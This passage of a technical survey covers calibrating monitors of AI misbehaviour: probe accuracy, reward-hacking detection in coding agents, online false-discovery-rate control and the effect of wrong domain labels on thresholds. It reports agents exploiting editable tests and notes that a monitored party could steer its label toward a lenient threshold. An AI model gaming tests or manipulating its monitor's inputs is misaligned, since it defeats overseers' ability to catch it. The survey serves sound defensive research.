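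In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi found the same problem in other probes. Llama's activations predicted a prompt's domain almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but the best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. In Qwen, one direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned model from its original, but the score along that direction never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action.

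### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, using prompts that permitted shortcuts. Some problems are easier to exploit than others, so a detector could do well by recognising the problem. To remove this effect of prevalence from their main measure, they calculated the AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results. A detector that knew only the problem would get 0.5.

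The correction matters most when exploits are concentrated in a few problems. Where the agent could edit the tests, 80% of the successful exploits came from three problems. CodeBERT, a language model fine-tuned to detect these exploits from the files, had an AUROC of 0.929 over all problems together but 0.737 within problems. The AUROC of a monitor that used activations fell only from 0.996 to 0.968, so that monitor was mostly detecting the exploits themselves.

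Pooling can also make a detector look worse. When Jiang and colleagues trained CodeBERT to detect all attempted shortcuts, including failed ones, its AUROC was 0.981 within problems and 0.952 overall. This could be because honest attempts score higher on some problems than on others, which makes scores from different problems harder to compare.

In the same experiments, prevalence depended strongly on the actions available to the agent. With prompts that no longer gave permission for shortcuts, the agent took one in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts when the tests were read-only, and in 19.5% of 3,040 attempts when it could edit them. The two groups of attempts used different sets of problems, which may explain part of the gap.

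Honest attempts also scored differently in the two settings. At one threshold, the activation monitor flagged 0.1% of honest attempts with read-only tests and 3.0% with editable ones. But about 87% of its alarms were correct in both settings, because shortcuts were also much more common with editable tests. The read-only figure is based on about 27 correct alarms and four false ones. Equalising the false-positive rates would have made the alarms more reliable in one setting than in the other. A model of risk accounts for differences in both the scores and the rate of shortcuts.

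### When labels are scarce

Logistic regression needs labelled misbehaviour. A local fdr that depends on context can be estimated from unlabelled scores instead. With x for the context, Lin and Tokdar (2026), in *Covariate-localized False Discovery Rates*, define it as

fdr(z, x) = p0(x) × f0(z) / f(z | x)

This is Efron's formula, except that the share of null cases and the density of all scores depend on the context. An earlier method, *False discovery rate regression* (2013), lets context change only the prevalence. In a search for pairs of neurons that fire in synchrony, it used the distance between the neurons and the similarity of their responses as context. At an FDR target of 10%, it made 763 discoveries, compared with 489 without context.

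Lin and Tokdar also let the scores of real effects vary with context. In their simulations, real effects sometimes lowered scores in one context and raised them in another. The earlier method exceeded its 10% target on average without finding many more real effects, because it modelled real effects as both raising and lowering scores in every context.

Both methods assume that null cases have the same distribution in every context, so the formula uses a single f0(z). A monitor's benign scores vary with context, so an engineer would again have to correct them first. A monitor may need both covariate adjustment and a joint model of risk. *Joint modeling, covariate adjustment, and interaction* (Kerr and Pepe, 2011) shows that these are different operations that agree only under specific conditions.

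A regression trained on labelled cases has a different weakness, because its predictions depend on how common shortcuts were in its training data. In the test data of Jiang and colleagues, 21.6% of read-only attempts contained shortcuts under the permissive prompt, and the odds were about 30 times lower under the neutral one. A risk of 50% fitted under the permissive prompt would therefore correspond to about 3% under the neutral prompt. Subtracting 3.4 from the log-odds corrects this if the score distributions stay the same. They stayed fairly close here, with average scores for honest attempts between 0 and 0.8 standard deviations lower under the neutral prompt, depending on the detector.

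## False alarms in a continuous stream of rare misbehaviour

A monitor that blocks replies or stops agents has to judge each transcript as it arrives, so it cannot collect a day's transcripts and rank them, as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires. Rerunning the procedure after every transcript does not solve the problem, because later transcripts can reverse an alarm after the monitor has already blocked the reply. With a 10% target, a p-value of 0.01 raises an alarm if it is the lowest of ten, because the cutoff for a single finding is 0.1/10. After 90 more benign transcripts, that cutoff falls to 0.1/100, or 0.001, and the procedure would normally withdraw the alarm.

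### Spending and regaining a budget

Online FDR control sets a threshold for each p-value before seeing it. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews the main methods, most of which limit the running total of the thresholds. A benign transcript with a threshold of 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm, so the sum of all the thresholds so far is an upper limit on the expected number of false alarms. LORD++ keeps this sum, divided by the number of alarms so far, at or below the target α, so each new alarm allows a larger sum.

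LORD++ starts with a budget w0, smaller than α. It gains α − w0 at the first alarm and α at each later one, and spends every sum according to a schedule γ1, γ2, γ3 and so on, which adds up to 1. If the alarms so far came at times t1, t2, t3 and so on, the threshold at time t is

threshold = w0 × γ(t) + (α − w0) × γ(t − t1) + α × [γ(t − t2) + γ(t − t3) + …]

Suppose α is 0.10, w0 is 0.05, and the schedule is 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, so the next transcript gets half of each sum.

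| Transcript | p-value | Threshold | Alarm | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.0250 | No | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.0083 | No | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | Yes | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0275 | No | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.0554 | Yes | 0.170 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.0701 | No | 0.100 |

The fourth threshold, for example, is 0.05/20 from the starting budget plus 0.05/2 from the first alarm. After seven transcripts, the thresholds add up to 0.20. With three alarms, the estimated share that are false is 0.20/3, or 6.7%.

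Transcripts 2 and 6 have the same p-value, but only transcript 6 raises an alarm, because earlier alarms refilled the budget. Statisticians call this piggybacking. It can cause a burst of false alarms even while the FDR over the whole stream stays within its target. A false alarm refills the budget as much as a correct one, because the method gets no feedback on which alarms were correct.

LORD++ keeps the FDR at or below α at every moment if the benign p-values are independent of each other and of the other p-values. It works well when discoveries are common. In Robertson and colleagues' comparison on a database of 172,328 tests on mouse genes, LORD++ made 8,517 discoveries, about twice as many as the fixed threshold of 0.0001 that the database's analysts used. Benjamini–Hochberg, applied to all the p-values at once, made 12,907.

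### How the budget runs out

When misbehaviour is rare, long stretches pass without an alarm and the thresholds sink towards zero, which is known as alpha-death. Rarity alone makes misbehaviour hard to flag, even for a batch procedure that tests all the transcripts together. Suppose 1 transcript in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, which adds 3 points to the score, as in the invented example of coding, negotiation and fiction. With a 10% target, a batch procedure run on 10,000 transcripts could flag the one bad transcript only if its p-value were at most 0.00001, which would happen about 10% of the time.

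LORD++ does worse because the arrival time of the next bad transcript is unknown, so it uses most of the reward from each alarm soon after that alarm. With the default schedule that Robertson and colleagues give, the reward from one alarm leaves a threshold of about 0.00000035 after 10,000 transcripts. The monitor then has a 2.5% chance of catching the bad transcript, and if it misses, the threshold keeps falling.

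The same thing can happen in a short stream. Robertson and colleagues applied LORD++ to seven treatments in a prostate cancer trial. Two treatments passed under Benjamini–Hochberg, including one with a p-value of 0.001, but neither passed under LORD++, whose threshold for the next treatment had fallen to 0.0002.

### Giving old decisions less weight

Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, prevent alpha-death by changing the error rate itself. Their version of the FDR counts an alarm from k steps ago as δ^k of an alarm, where δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 0.99, an alarm from 100 steps ago counts as 0.37 and one from 500 steps ago as less than 0.01. The quantity they control is the expected value of

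discounted false alarms / (discounted alarms + η)

where η is a small constant that keeps the ratio defined when there are no recent alarms. As old spending also fades, the method can always afford a threshold of at least

α × η × (1 − δ)

Earlier researchers had used the same discounting but suggested pausing the test when thresholds became too low. Rebjock and colleagues object that a paused test would miss even the most extreme cases, and that nobody had proved the error rate stays under control after the test restarts.

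The tests used simulated streams of 20,000 observations, of which between 0.01% and 90% were anomalous. As anomalies became rarer, the ordinary methods soon detected almost nothing. The discounted versions still caught a substantial share, but precision fell.

The reason is that the discounted guarantee allows many more false alarms than an ordinary FDR of 10%. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.99 and η = 1, the minimum threshold is 0.001. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a monitor at this minimum raises about ten false alarms per 10,000 transcripts and catches the one bad transcript 46% of the time, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. It still meets the 10% target because the target applies to the ratio averaged over all moments, and at most moments there has been no recent alarm, so the ratio is close to zero. A smaller η would reduce the false alarms but also lower the minimum threshold.

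Rebjock and colleagues also compared their rules with fixed thresholds and found a similar trade-off between precision and detection. They think the advantage of their rules is that a user can choose a precision target in advance, without labelled data. This advantage is doubtful for rare misbehaviour, because the target no longer describes ordinary precision. The rule would also stay near its minimum most of the time, making it almost a fixed threshold.

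On data from computer servers, where 4.16% of time points were anomalous, the discounted rules detected more anomalies than the ordinary rules at strict targets. Misbehaviour is probably much rarer than 4.16% in most traffic.

### Charging each alarm its local fdr

An empirical Bayes version of the budget avoids alpha-death without discounting. In *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control*, Gang, Sun and Wang (2020) let each alarm change the budget by α minus its local fdr. With a target α of 10%, an alarm with a local fdr of 0.02 adds 0.08. A second alarm at 0.15 subtracts 0.05 and leaves 0.03. The monitor could not then raise an alarm at 0.25, which would subtract 0.15, but it can always raise one below 0.10. This is an online form of Cai and Sun's running average. To prevent piggybacking, Gang and colleagues also cap the local fdr of any single alarm,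 at a level based on recent cases.

The rule estimates prevalence from a moving window, so it adapts when misbehaviour comes in bursts, as it might if a new attack spread among users. The test data were half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers, which included five known disruptions such as a snowstorm. The rule flagged 201 time points within the disrupted periods, compared with 178 for LORD++ and 179 for Benjamini–Hochberg applied to the whole series.

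Isolated misbehaviour is still hard to detect. When 1 in 10,000 transcripts is bad, a transcript must score 5.3 points above the benign mean for its local false discovery rate to fall below 0.10, and only about 1% of bad transcripts in the invented example score that high.

### How many benign cases a stream needs

With n calibration cases, an empirical p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is 0.001 for 999 cases. In a stream, this limit can permanently prevent the monitor from raising alarms. If the seven-transcript run above had begun with six transcripts that raised no alarm, the seventh threshold would have been 0.0009, which is below that minimum. No score could have raised an alarm from then on, because only an alarm could have refilled the budget.

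Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023), in *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*, therefore choose the calibration size to fit the thresholds. They apply Benjamini–Hochberg to a window of the last m cases, where the possible cutoffs are α/m, 2α/m and so on. They also drop the 1 from the p-value formula, so p is simply the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new one, and it can be zero. Such p-values are usually too small, but Krönert and colleagues prove that the FDR within a window of independent cases stays at or below α when

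n = ℓ × m/α − 1, for a whole number ℓ

With m = 100 and α = 0.1, the smallest such n is 999. The steps between possible p-values then match the steps between cutoffs. With one more calibration case, the steps no longer match. In their simulation with a shared calibration set, the FDR was 9.7% with 999 cases and 15.4% with 1,000. At exactly 999, the standard formula with the added 1 would give the same alarms. With fewer cases, the standard formula could never flag a lone anomaly in the window, which is what matters in practice.

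Controlling the FDR in every window does not control it over the stream. When Krönert and colleagues divided 1,000 cases into ten windows and held the FDR at 10% in each, the rate over all 1,000 was more than 20%. A window without alarms counts as zero in the average over windows but adds no correct alarms to the total. They correct for this with a stricter target inside each window:

α′ = α / (1 + (1 − α)/(m × π))

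where π is prevalence. The formula assumes that the detector finds nearly every anomaly, and it relies on an approximation that they checked only by simulation. With m = 100 and π = 1%, α′ is 5.3% and the calibration set needs 1,899 cases. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 it needs about 91,000, and a shorter window hardly helps, because about 90,000 of these are needed whatever its length.

Updating a calibration set only with cases that raised no alarm can increase false alarms. Krönert and colleagues tried a moving set of the latest such cases. Each false alarm kept a high-scoring benign case out of the set, which made later p-values too small and caused more false alarms. For anomalies 4 standard deviations from normal and a 10% target, the FDR was 33.5%, compared with 10.0% when the set contained all the truly normal cases. With a 20% target, it reached 83.3%. An operator who updates a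 monitor's calibration set should therefore include benign transcripts that raised false alarms.

### One threshold for every step of an output

Schirmer and colleagues avoid a budget by limiting the share of safe outputs that raise an alarm, rather than the share of alarms that are false. Their monitor compares the estimated probability of safety with the same threshold, λ, after every step. Because they calibrate λ on complete outputs, the limit already accounts for false alarms accumulating over steps.

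They set λ in two ways. Conformal risk control limits the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. For n safe calibration outputs and a limit of ε, it picks the highest λ for which

(false alarms in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The other method calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and picks the highest λ that keeps the bound at or below ε. With 199 safe outputs in the calibration set and a 5% limit, conformal risk control allows nine false alarms in that set. The 95% confidence bound that Schirmer and colleagues use allows three.

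One of their two tasks was to catch wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate model scored each step of the solutions. Both thresholds kept false alarms within their limits for both models. Correct alarms came about halfway through a solution, much earlier than with a more complex method that fits a classifier for every step, but that method tended to find more of the wrong solutions.

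The other task was to catch harmful output. The monitor detected nearly all harmful outputs on one data set, using a scoring model trained for that data. It detected less than 80% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, where it used a general safety classifier called Llama Guard. The quality of the score also mattered in mathematics. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when it used the step-scoring model, but only about half when it used Mistral's own token probabilities.

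Schirmer and colleagues did not test domain shift. Their guarantees assume that calibration and deployment outputs come from the same distribution. They also note that using one λ for all steps does not account for scores that tend to change as an output gets longer.

### When the mix of traffic changes during the day

A change in the mix of domains breaks that assumption even if nothing changes within any domain. In the invented example, suppose an operator calibrates one threshold on pooled daytime traffic to flag 1% of benign transcripts, and gets 3.00. At night, programmers log off and fiction grows from 10% to 60% of traffic.

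| Domain | Share by day | Share at night | False-positive rate, cut of 3.00 | False-positive rate, cut of 3.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 30% | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| Negotiation | 10% | 10% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Fiction | 10% | 60% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| All traffic | | | 1.0% by day, 4.3% at night | 1.0% at night |

With the daytime threshold, false alarms more than quadruple at night, and 94% of them come from fiction. If the operator recalibrates on night traffic, the threshold rises to 3.65 and the overall false alarm rate returns to 1%. But the detection rate in coding then drops from 50% to 26%, only because more people are writing fiction.

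Such a change can also cause errors in rules that learn from recent traffic. Gang and colleagues let prevalence and the scores of real anomalies vary over time but assume that the distribution of benign scores stays the same. They estimate prevalence from how many p-values are large. If an engineer used the pooled daytime scores as the benign distribution and counted p-values above 0.5, the method would estimate that nearly half of the night's transcripts contain misbehaviour.

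Setting a separate threshold for each domain keeps the false-positive rate at 1% whatever the mix of domains. Precision still falls from about 39% by day to 24% at night, because more of the stream is fiction at night and misbehaviour is rarer in fiction.

### One budget or one per domain

An operator controlling the FDR in the stream must also decide whether domains share a budget. Suppose each domain has its own benign calibration set, so that its p-values are valid. With a shared budget, alarms in coding make the thresholds in fiction more lenient. If all three alarms in the seven-transcript run had come from coding and the seventh transcript were a story, the story's threshold would be 0.07. The FDR over all traffic could stay at 10% while almost every alarm in fiction was false, as happened with the back half of the brain scans.

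Separate budgets prevent this transfer, but a domain with little misbehaviour can then use up its own budget. In fiction, where 1 story in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, the reward from one alarm leaves a threshold of about 0.000004 after 1,000 stories under the default schedule. At that threshold, the monitor would catch about 7% of the stories that contain misbehaviour, and it would need about 250,000 benign stories to calculate a p-value that small.

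Separate guarantees for each domain also do not always add up to an overall guarantee. Suppose 20 domains each have a 10% target and none contains any misbehaviour, so every alarm is false. Each domain has up to a 10% chance of raising an alarm, so the chance of at least one across all 20 can reach 88%. The expected number of false alarms is still small, so this may not matter to an operator who cares mainly about reviewers' time.

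Robertson and colleagues describe two compromises. The first uses weights to give higher thresholds to domains where misbehaviour is more likely, while keeping a single budget, though the guarantee still covers only the total. The second is possible if alarms go to reviewers instead of blocking replies. The monitor can then collect transcripts into small batches and rank those within each batch, which detects more misbehaviour than deciding on one transcript at a time. Each domain could have its own batches, but in a small domain most batches would contain no misbehaviour.

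In domains where misbehaviour is very rare, a fixed threshold based on the domain's own benign scores seems better than online FDR control. Its false-alarm workload is predictable, and its sensitivity does not depend on when the last alarm occurred. Online FDR control is more useful when misbehaviour surges and correct alarms are frequent enough to replenish its error budget.

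## What happens when the domain label is wrong

Separate thresholds help only if the monitor uses the right one for each transcript. To choose it, the monitor needs a label for the transcript's domain, and that label can be wrong.

### Where labels come from and how they fail

An operator can take the domain label from the product, since traffic from a coding assistant is mostly code. The agent's tools are another clue, because an agent with a compiler is probably programming. Customers can also declare a purpose when they open an account. In a general chat app, a classifier usually has to infer the domain from the text.

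All of these sources produce simple errors. A coding assistant will write a story if someone asks for one, and a customer's declared purpose may go out of date. Vocabulary can also mislead classifiers. According to *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026), a system that picks a specialist by similarity may send any text full of technical terms to its computer science specialist, so a thriller about hackers could be labelled as coding.

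Sometimes no single label fits the whole transcript. A user building a game may want both code and dialogue, and a session that starts with debugging may end with a short story. An operator could label each part of the transcript separately, much as the Iris probe uses different thresholds for requests and replies, but each extra label could be wrong. A label can also be correct but too broad, as "question answering" was in AutoMonitor-Bench. If the monitored party can influence the label, it can also get itself a more lenient threshold.

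### How label errors change the error rates

In the invented example, the cuts for a local fdr of 0.5 were 3.03 in coding, 4.26 in negotiation and 5.30 in fiction. The table shows the results of applying each cut to transcripts from each true domain.

| True domain | Benign flagged: coding cut | Negotiation cut | Fiction cut | Misbehaviour caught: coding cut | Negotiation cut | Fiction cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
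| Coding | 0.12% | 0.001% | almost 0% | 49% | 10% | 1% |
| Negotiation | 2.1% | 0.05% | 0.001% | 83% | 40% | 10% |
| Fiction | 6.3% | 0.29% | 0.007% | 93% | 59% | 21% |

Let C(j | d) be the share of transcripts from domain d that get label j. These shares form a confusion matrix. If t_j is the cut for label j, the error rates in domain d are

false-positive rate = sum over j of C(j | d) × P(benign score in d > t_j)

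detection rate = sum over j of C(j | d) × P(misbehaving score in d > t_j)

Suppose 2% of fiction is mislabelled as coding and the rest is labelled correctly. The false-positive rate in fiction is then 0.98 × 0.007% + 0.02 × 6.3%, or 0.13%, about eighteen times the rate with correct labels. The expected number of false alarms in fiction rises from 0.7 to 13, and about 95% of them come from the mislabelled stories.

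The opposite error, labelling coding transcripts as fiction, is less visible. If 2% of coding transcripts are mislabelled this way, the detection rate in coding falls only from 49% to 48%. But the monitor catches only 1% of the misbehaviour in the mislabelled transcripts, so they are practically unmonitored.

An operator who counts false alarms by assigned label would miss the problem in fiction. The false alarm rate among transcripts labelled fiction stays at 0.007%, and the rate among those labelled coding rises only from 0.12% to 0.14%, because the 200 misfiled stories are mixed in with 80,000 coding transcripts. Reviewers would have to record the true domain of each false alarm to find the cause.

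A small rate of labelling errors in a large domain can also distort a small domain's data. If 2% of coding transcripts are labelled as fiction, they add 1,600 transcripts to the 10,000 stories, including 16 that contain misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour among transcripts labelled as fiction more than doubles, from 0.10% to 0.22%, so an audit of those transcripts would overestimate misbehaviour in fiction.

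These formulas assume that misfiled transcripts score like others from their true domain. Stories that resemble code may well score higher than other stories. If the misfiled 2% of stories scored 2 points higher, the coding cut would flag 68% of them, and the false-positive rate in fiction would be about 190 times the correct rate instead of 18 times.

Incorrect domain labels can raise or lower the error rate, depending on which domains are confused. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that incorrect outcome labels in the calibration data, by contrast, usually make a conformal method more cautious.

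### Guarantees for noisy groups

Fairness researchers have studied the same problem, because companies often have to guess a person's group from indirect evidence. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) proved that if a classifier meets a target within each labelled group, it misses the target in each true group by at most the share of that group's members who have the wrong label. This simple form of the result requires each labelled group to be the same size as the true one.

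Suppose a monitor flags at most 1% of the benign transcripts labelled fiction, and 2% of benign stories have the wrong label. The false-positive rate among true stories could then be as high as 3%, because the monitor might flag every mislabelled story. A bound of 3% may be acceptable when the target is 10%, but it gives almost no assurance when the target is 0.1%.

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, proved a similar result for predicted probabilities. Let e be the share of all cases that the labels wrongly place inside or outside a group, and let MSE be the mean squared error of the predictions. Then

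calibration error in the true group ≤ calibration error in the labelled group + min(e, √(MSE × e))

The errors here are averages over all traffic, so dividing them by a group's share of traffic gives the error within that group. If 2% of fiction has the wrong label and fiction is 10% of traffic, e is 0.2%. The extra error within fiction could then be as large as 2 percentage points, twenty times the true prevalence of 0.1%.

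### Wrong labels in false discovery rate control

Some false discovery rate (FDR) methods use extra information about each case, called a covariate, to decide where to look for real effects. Korthauer, Kimes and colleagues (2019), in *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology*, compared six of these newer methods with two classic ones. One of the six uses the precision of each measurement instead of a general covariate. In simulations repeated 100 times each, they ran the covariate methods with an informative covariate and with a random one. With the random covariate, the newer methods generally found about as many real effects as the classic ones, because they estimate from the data how much weight to give the covariate.

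In these simulations the covariate affected only prevalence, so they don't establish that a random domain label is harmless in general. The methods require that the covariate carry no information about the p-value of a null case. Korthauer and colleagues found that gene set size broke this rule in one test, because small sets tended to get low p-values even when there was no real effect. They left that test out of their main results.

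A domain label breaks the same rule unless the engineer first corrects the benign scores, and that correction depends on the label being right. In the invented example, a benign story that scores 3.5 has a p-value of 2.3% when compared with other stories and 0.02% when compared with code. Labelling the story as code therefore makes its p-value about a hundred times too small, and the FDR method cannot detect the error.

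One method in the comparison divided the cases into 20 groups and estimated a local fdr within each. It exceeded its FDR target when there were 10,000 or fewer cases in total, or when fewer than 20% of cases were real effects. Misbehaviour is normally far rarer than that, so this method could exceed its target even with correct labels.

*Covariate Adaptive False Discovery Rate Control with Applications to Omics-Wide Multiple Testing* (Zhang and Chen, 2019) presents a method that controls the FDR in large samples even if its model of the covariate is wrong. This protects against a mistaken belief about which domains contain more misbehaviour, but probably not against p-values calculated from the wrong benign distribution. Across 61 data sets in *Leveraging biological and statistical covariates improves the detection power in epigenome-wide association*, the most informative covariate improved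 this method's detection by a median of 68% over a classic method. That paper also proposes a statistical test of whether a covariate is informative, which an operator could adapt to check domain labels before relying on them.

### Sending text to the wrong detector

A domain label can also determine which detector is used. In *Domain Gating Ensemble Networks for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Tripathi, Dugan and colleagues (2025) trained ten detectors of AI-written text, one for each domain in the MAGE training data. A separate classifier, the router, estimates the probability of each domain and combines the scores from the detectors for the two most likely domains, weighted by those probabilities.

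A detector trained on the wrong domain can do worse than guessing. On posts from a Reddit debating forum, the detector trained on that forum had an AUROC of 0.998. The other nine averaged 0.78, and the one trained on five-sentence stories scored 0.444, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. An equal vote of all ten, which needs no label, reached 0.951. Using the label to choose a detector is therefore better than the vote here if the label is usually right, but a wrong detector chosen at random would, on average, do much worse than the vote.

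Over all 14 test domains, including four that were not in the training data, the router's AUROC was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for the equal vote. A single detector of the same size as each specialist, trained on all ten of the other domains, had an AUROC of 0.884. But within those ten domains, the single detector's average AUROC was 0.987, close to the router's 0.990, and the two were also close on average in the four new domains. Most of the router's advantage over the single detector therefore probably comes from making scores more comparable between domains.

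The detector from the most similar domain is not always the best choice. *DEER* (2025) tested five single-domain detectors on texts from new domains. Among texts that only some of the detectors classified correctly, the detector from the most similar domain was often wrong. *DEER* therefore trains its router on whether the final detection is correct instead of on domain similarity.

Routing can also help safety monitors. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 32,460 samples covering 15 categories of unsafe content, and a router that sends each conversation to specialised detectors. The router and its detectors identified specific threats better than strong general detectors did.

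### Weighting by the probability of each domain

A classifier that is unsure can pass on its uncertainty instead of a single label. If q_d is the probability that a transcript belongs to domain d, the mixed local fdr at score s is

fdr(s) = sum over d of q_d × (1 − π_d) × f0_d(s) / sum over d of q_d × f_d(s)

Here π_d is the prevalence in domain d, f0_d the density of benign scores and f_d the density of all scores.

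Suppose a transcript scores 3.5 and the classifier gives it a 60% chance of being coding and a 40% chance of being fiction. With a hard label, the monitor would treat it as coding, calculate an 80% chance of misbehaviour and raise an alarm. The mixed calculation gives a 9% chance. A score of 3.5 is very rare for benign code but common for a benign story, so the score is evidence that the transcript is fiction.

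The mixed cut for such a transcript is about 4.85. Averaging the coding and fiction cuts with the same weights would give 3.94, a score at which the chance of misbehaviour is only 17%. Among 1,000 transcripts with these probabilities, the hard label would raise about 26 false alarms and catch 3.3 of the 6.4 bad transcripts. The mixed cut would raise 0.2 false alarms and catch 0.3 bad transcripts. It would make far fewer errors in total, mainly because it flags almost none of the transcripts whose domain is unclear.

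Similar weighting can control the false-positive rate without assuming the shape of any distribution. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, choose the lowest threshold t for which

sum over k of q_k × m_k(t) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where n_k is the number of calibration cases from domain k and m_k(t) is the number of those that score t or less. With plenty of benign data and a 1% limit, the transcript above would get a threshold of 3.47, between coding's 2.33 and fiction's 3.83. The limit holds only on average, however. At 3.47, the monitor flags 0.03% of benign code and 2.5% of benign stories.

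Wang, Bakman and colleagues tested this on image recognition, where each prediction was a set of answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. (Leaving out the right answer corresponds to a false alarm.) There were 26 domains, and the researchers created 100 test collections with very different mixes of them. These are the results for one of their models:

| Method | Average coverage | Standard deviation between collections |
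|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 90.5% | 2.6 points |
| Weighted by each image's domain probabilities | 91.0% | 0.9 points |
| Weighted by the collection's average probabilities | 91.2% | 0.6 points |
| Weighted by the collection's true mix | 91.2% | 0.6 points |

Using estimated probabilities therefore worked almost as well as knowing the true mix. When the collections differed less, the standard deviation fell to 1.1 points for the single threshold and 0.4 points for the weighted method. The test measured coverage for each collection as a whole, so it does not show whether every domain within a collection reached 90%.

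The guarantee for individual weights requires the domain classifier's probabilities to stay accurate in every mix of traffic. This is demanding because the correct probability for the same text changes with the mix. In the earlier example of night traffic, fiction grew from 10% to 60% of transcripts and coding shrank from 80% to 30%, so a transcript with a 40% chance of being fiction by day would have a 91% chance at night. Wang, Bakman and colleagues think well-trained classifiers are usually accurate enough. Using the average probabilities for a whole batch is less demanding, because only the average has to be right.

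### Overlapping groups

Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, aim for the right error rate within each true group, even when membership is unknown for new cases. They fit one number, β, for each group and set the threshold to

threshold = sum over groups of P(case belongs to group) × β

They fit all the βs together by quantile regression on the calibration data, so that each group's error rate is close to the target. The groups may overlap, so a game's dialogue could count as both coding and fiction.

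One test of the method used income predictions for people in 31 US states, with 4,000 calibration cases per state and the state hidden at test time. Over 100 repetitions, the method came closer to the target rate, on average across states, than a single threshold or the strictest state's threshold. In a second test, on toxic comments in 16 overlapping groups, it was the most accurate method when groups had more than 500 calibration cases on average. With an average of 250 cases per group, a simpler method that ignored the demographic groups did better.

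The guarantee assumes the membership probabilities are known exactly, and the possible error for a group is inversely proportional to its share of the data. A group with 1% of the data could have an error ten times as large as one with 10%. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) also studies groups hidden at test time. Two existing methods helped somewhat when the available features fully determined the group, but largely failed when the features were only partly informative about it. The paper's own method did better by using the known groups of the calibration cases.

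### Strict thresholds and audits

A simpler remedy is to use the strictest threshold among the domains a transcript might plausibly belong to. This protects benign users whichever of those domains is the true one, but it can make the monitor miss many more bad transcripts. If the monitor used the fiction threshold for everything, it would catch about 15 of the 860 bad transcripts. Wang, Bakman and colleagues likewise found that calibrating for the hardest domain made their prediction sets far more cautious than necessary. But if only 5% of coding transcripts were ambiguous, using the fiction threshold only for those would lower the detection rate in coding from 49% to 46%.

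To estimate how much protection is needed, reviewers can record the true domain of a random sample of transcripts and compare it with the assigned label. This takes much less time than looking for misbehaviour. If they find that 10 of 500 stories were labelled as coding, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 1.0% to 3.6%. By the formula above, that range gives a false-positive rate in fiction of 0.07% to 0.24%. But if fiction is a tenth of traffic, reviewers would have to sort about 5,000 random transcripts to find 500 stories.

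If only the mix of domains is unknown, a smaller audit is enough. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that estimating the mix from m cases weakens the coverage guarantee by at most 1/(m + 1). A 1% limit on false positives would become 2% with 99 cases and 1.1% with 999.

An operator who knows the confusion matrix still can't tell which transcripts have the wrong label. When 2% of fiction is labelled as coding, it makes up only 0.25% of the transcripts with that label. Including it in the mixed local fdr raises the coding cut only from 3.03 to 3.06, which prevents fewer than one of the 13 false alarms in fiction. To lower the false-positive rate in fiction from 0.13% to 0.10%, the operator would have to raise the coding cut to 3.18, and the detection rate in coding would fall from 49% to 43%. A label probability for each transcript is much more useful, because the operator can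 then raise the cut only for transcripts whose label is in doubt.

Wang, Guo and colleagues use an audit to estimate how likely each true group is given each label. They then train the classifier to meet its target under every assignment of cases to groups that fits those estimates. This compromise is less cautious than assuming that every mislabelled case could be the worst possible one.

### When a single threshold does better

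If a false alarm and a miss count equally, the best single cut in the invented example is about 4.05. It gives about 779 errors, compared with 551 for separate cuts with correct labels and 860 with no monitor.

Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong in every domain, and the errors are split evenly between the two other domains. The total is then about 551 + 666ε, which reaches 779, the total without labels, when ε is 34%. Labels that are right only two thirds of the time are therefore about as good as no labels, but the two monitors would still behave very differently. The one with labels would catch about 297 bad transcripts and raise 216 false alarms, while the single cut would catch 148 and raise 67.

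Users in a single domain can be worse off at a much lower rate of mislabelling. The single cut gives 54 false alarms in fiction. Separate cuts give more than that once 8.5% of stories are labelled as coding, although the total over all domains is still far lower. If a company added a story-writing feature to its coding product and all fiction got the coding label, a monitor with separate cuts would make about 1,170 errors, more than with a single cut or no monitor.

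These comparisons keep the cuts designed for correct labels. An engineer could instead choose the cuts using data with the same faulty labels that the monitor will receive. With enough data, using the labels could then never increase the total number of errors, because the engineer could give every label the same cut if the labels were useless.

With little data, even correct labels can do harm, because separate thresholds for each domain become noisy, as they did in the survey that Rafe and Das studied.

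## What happens in a domain the monitor has not seen

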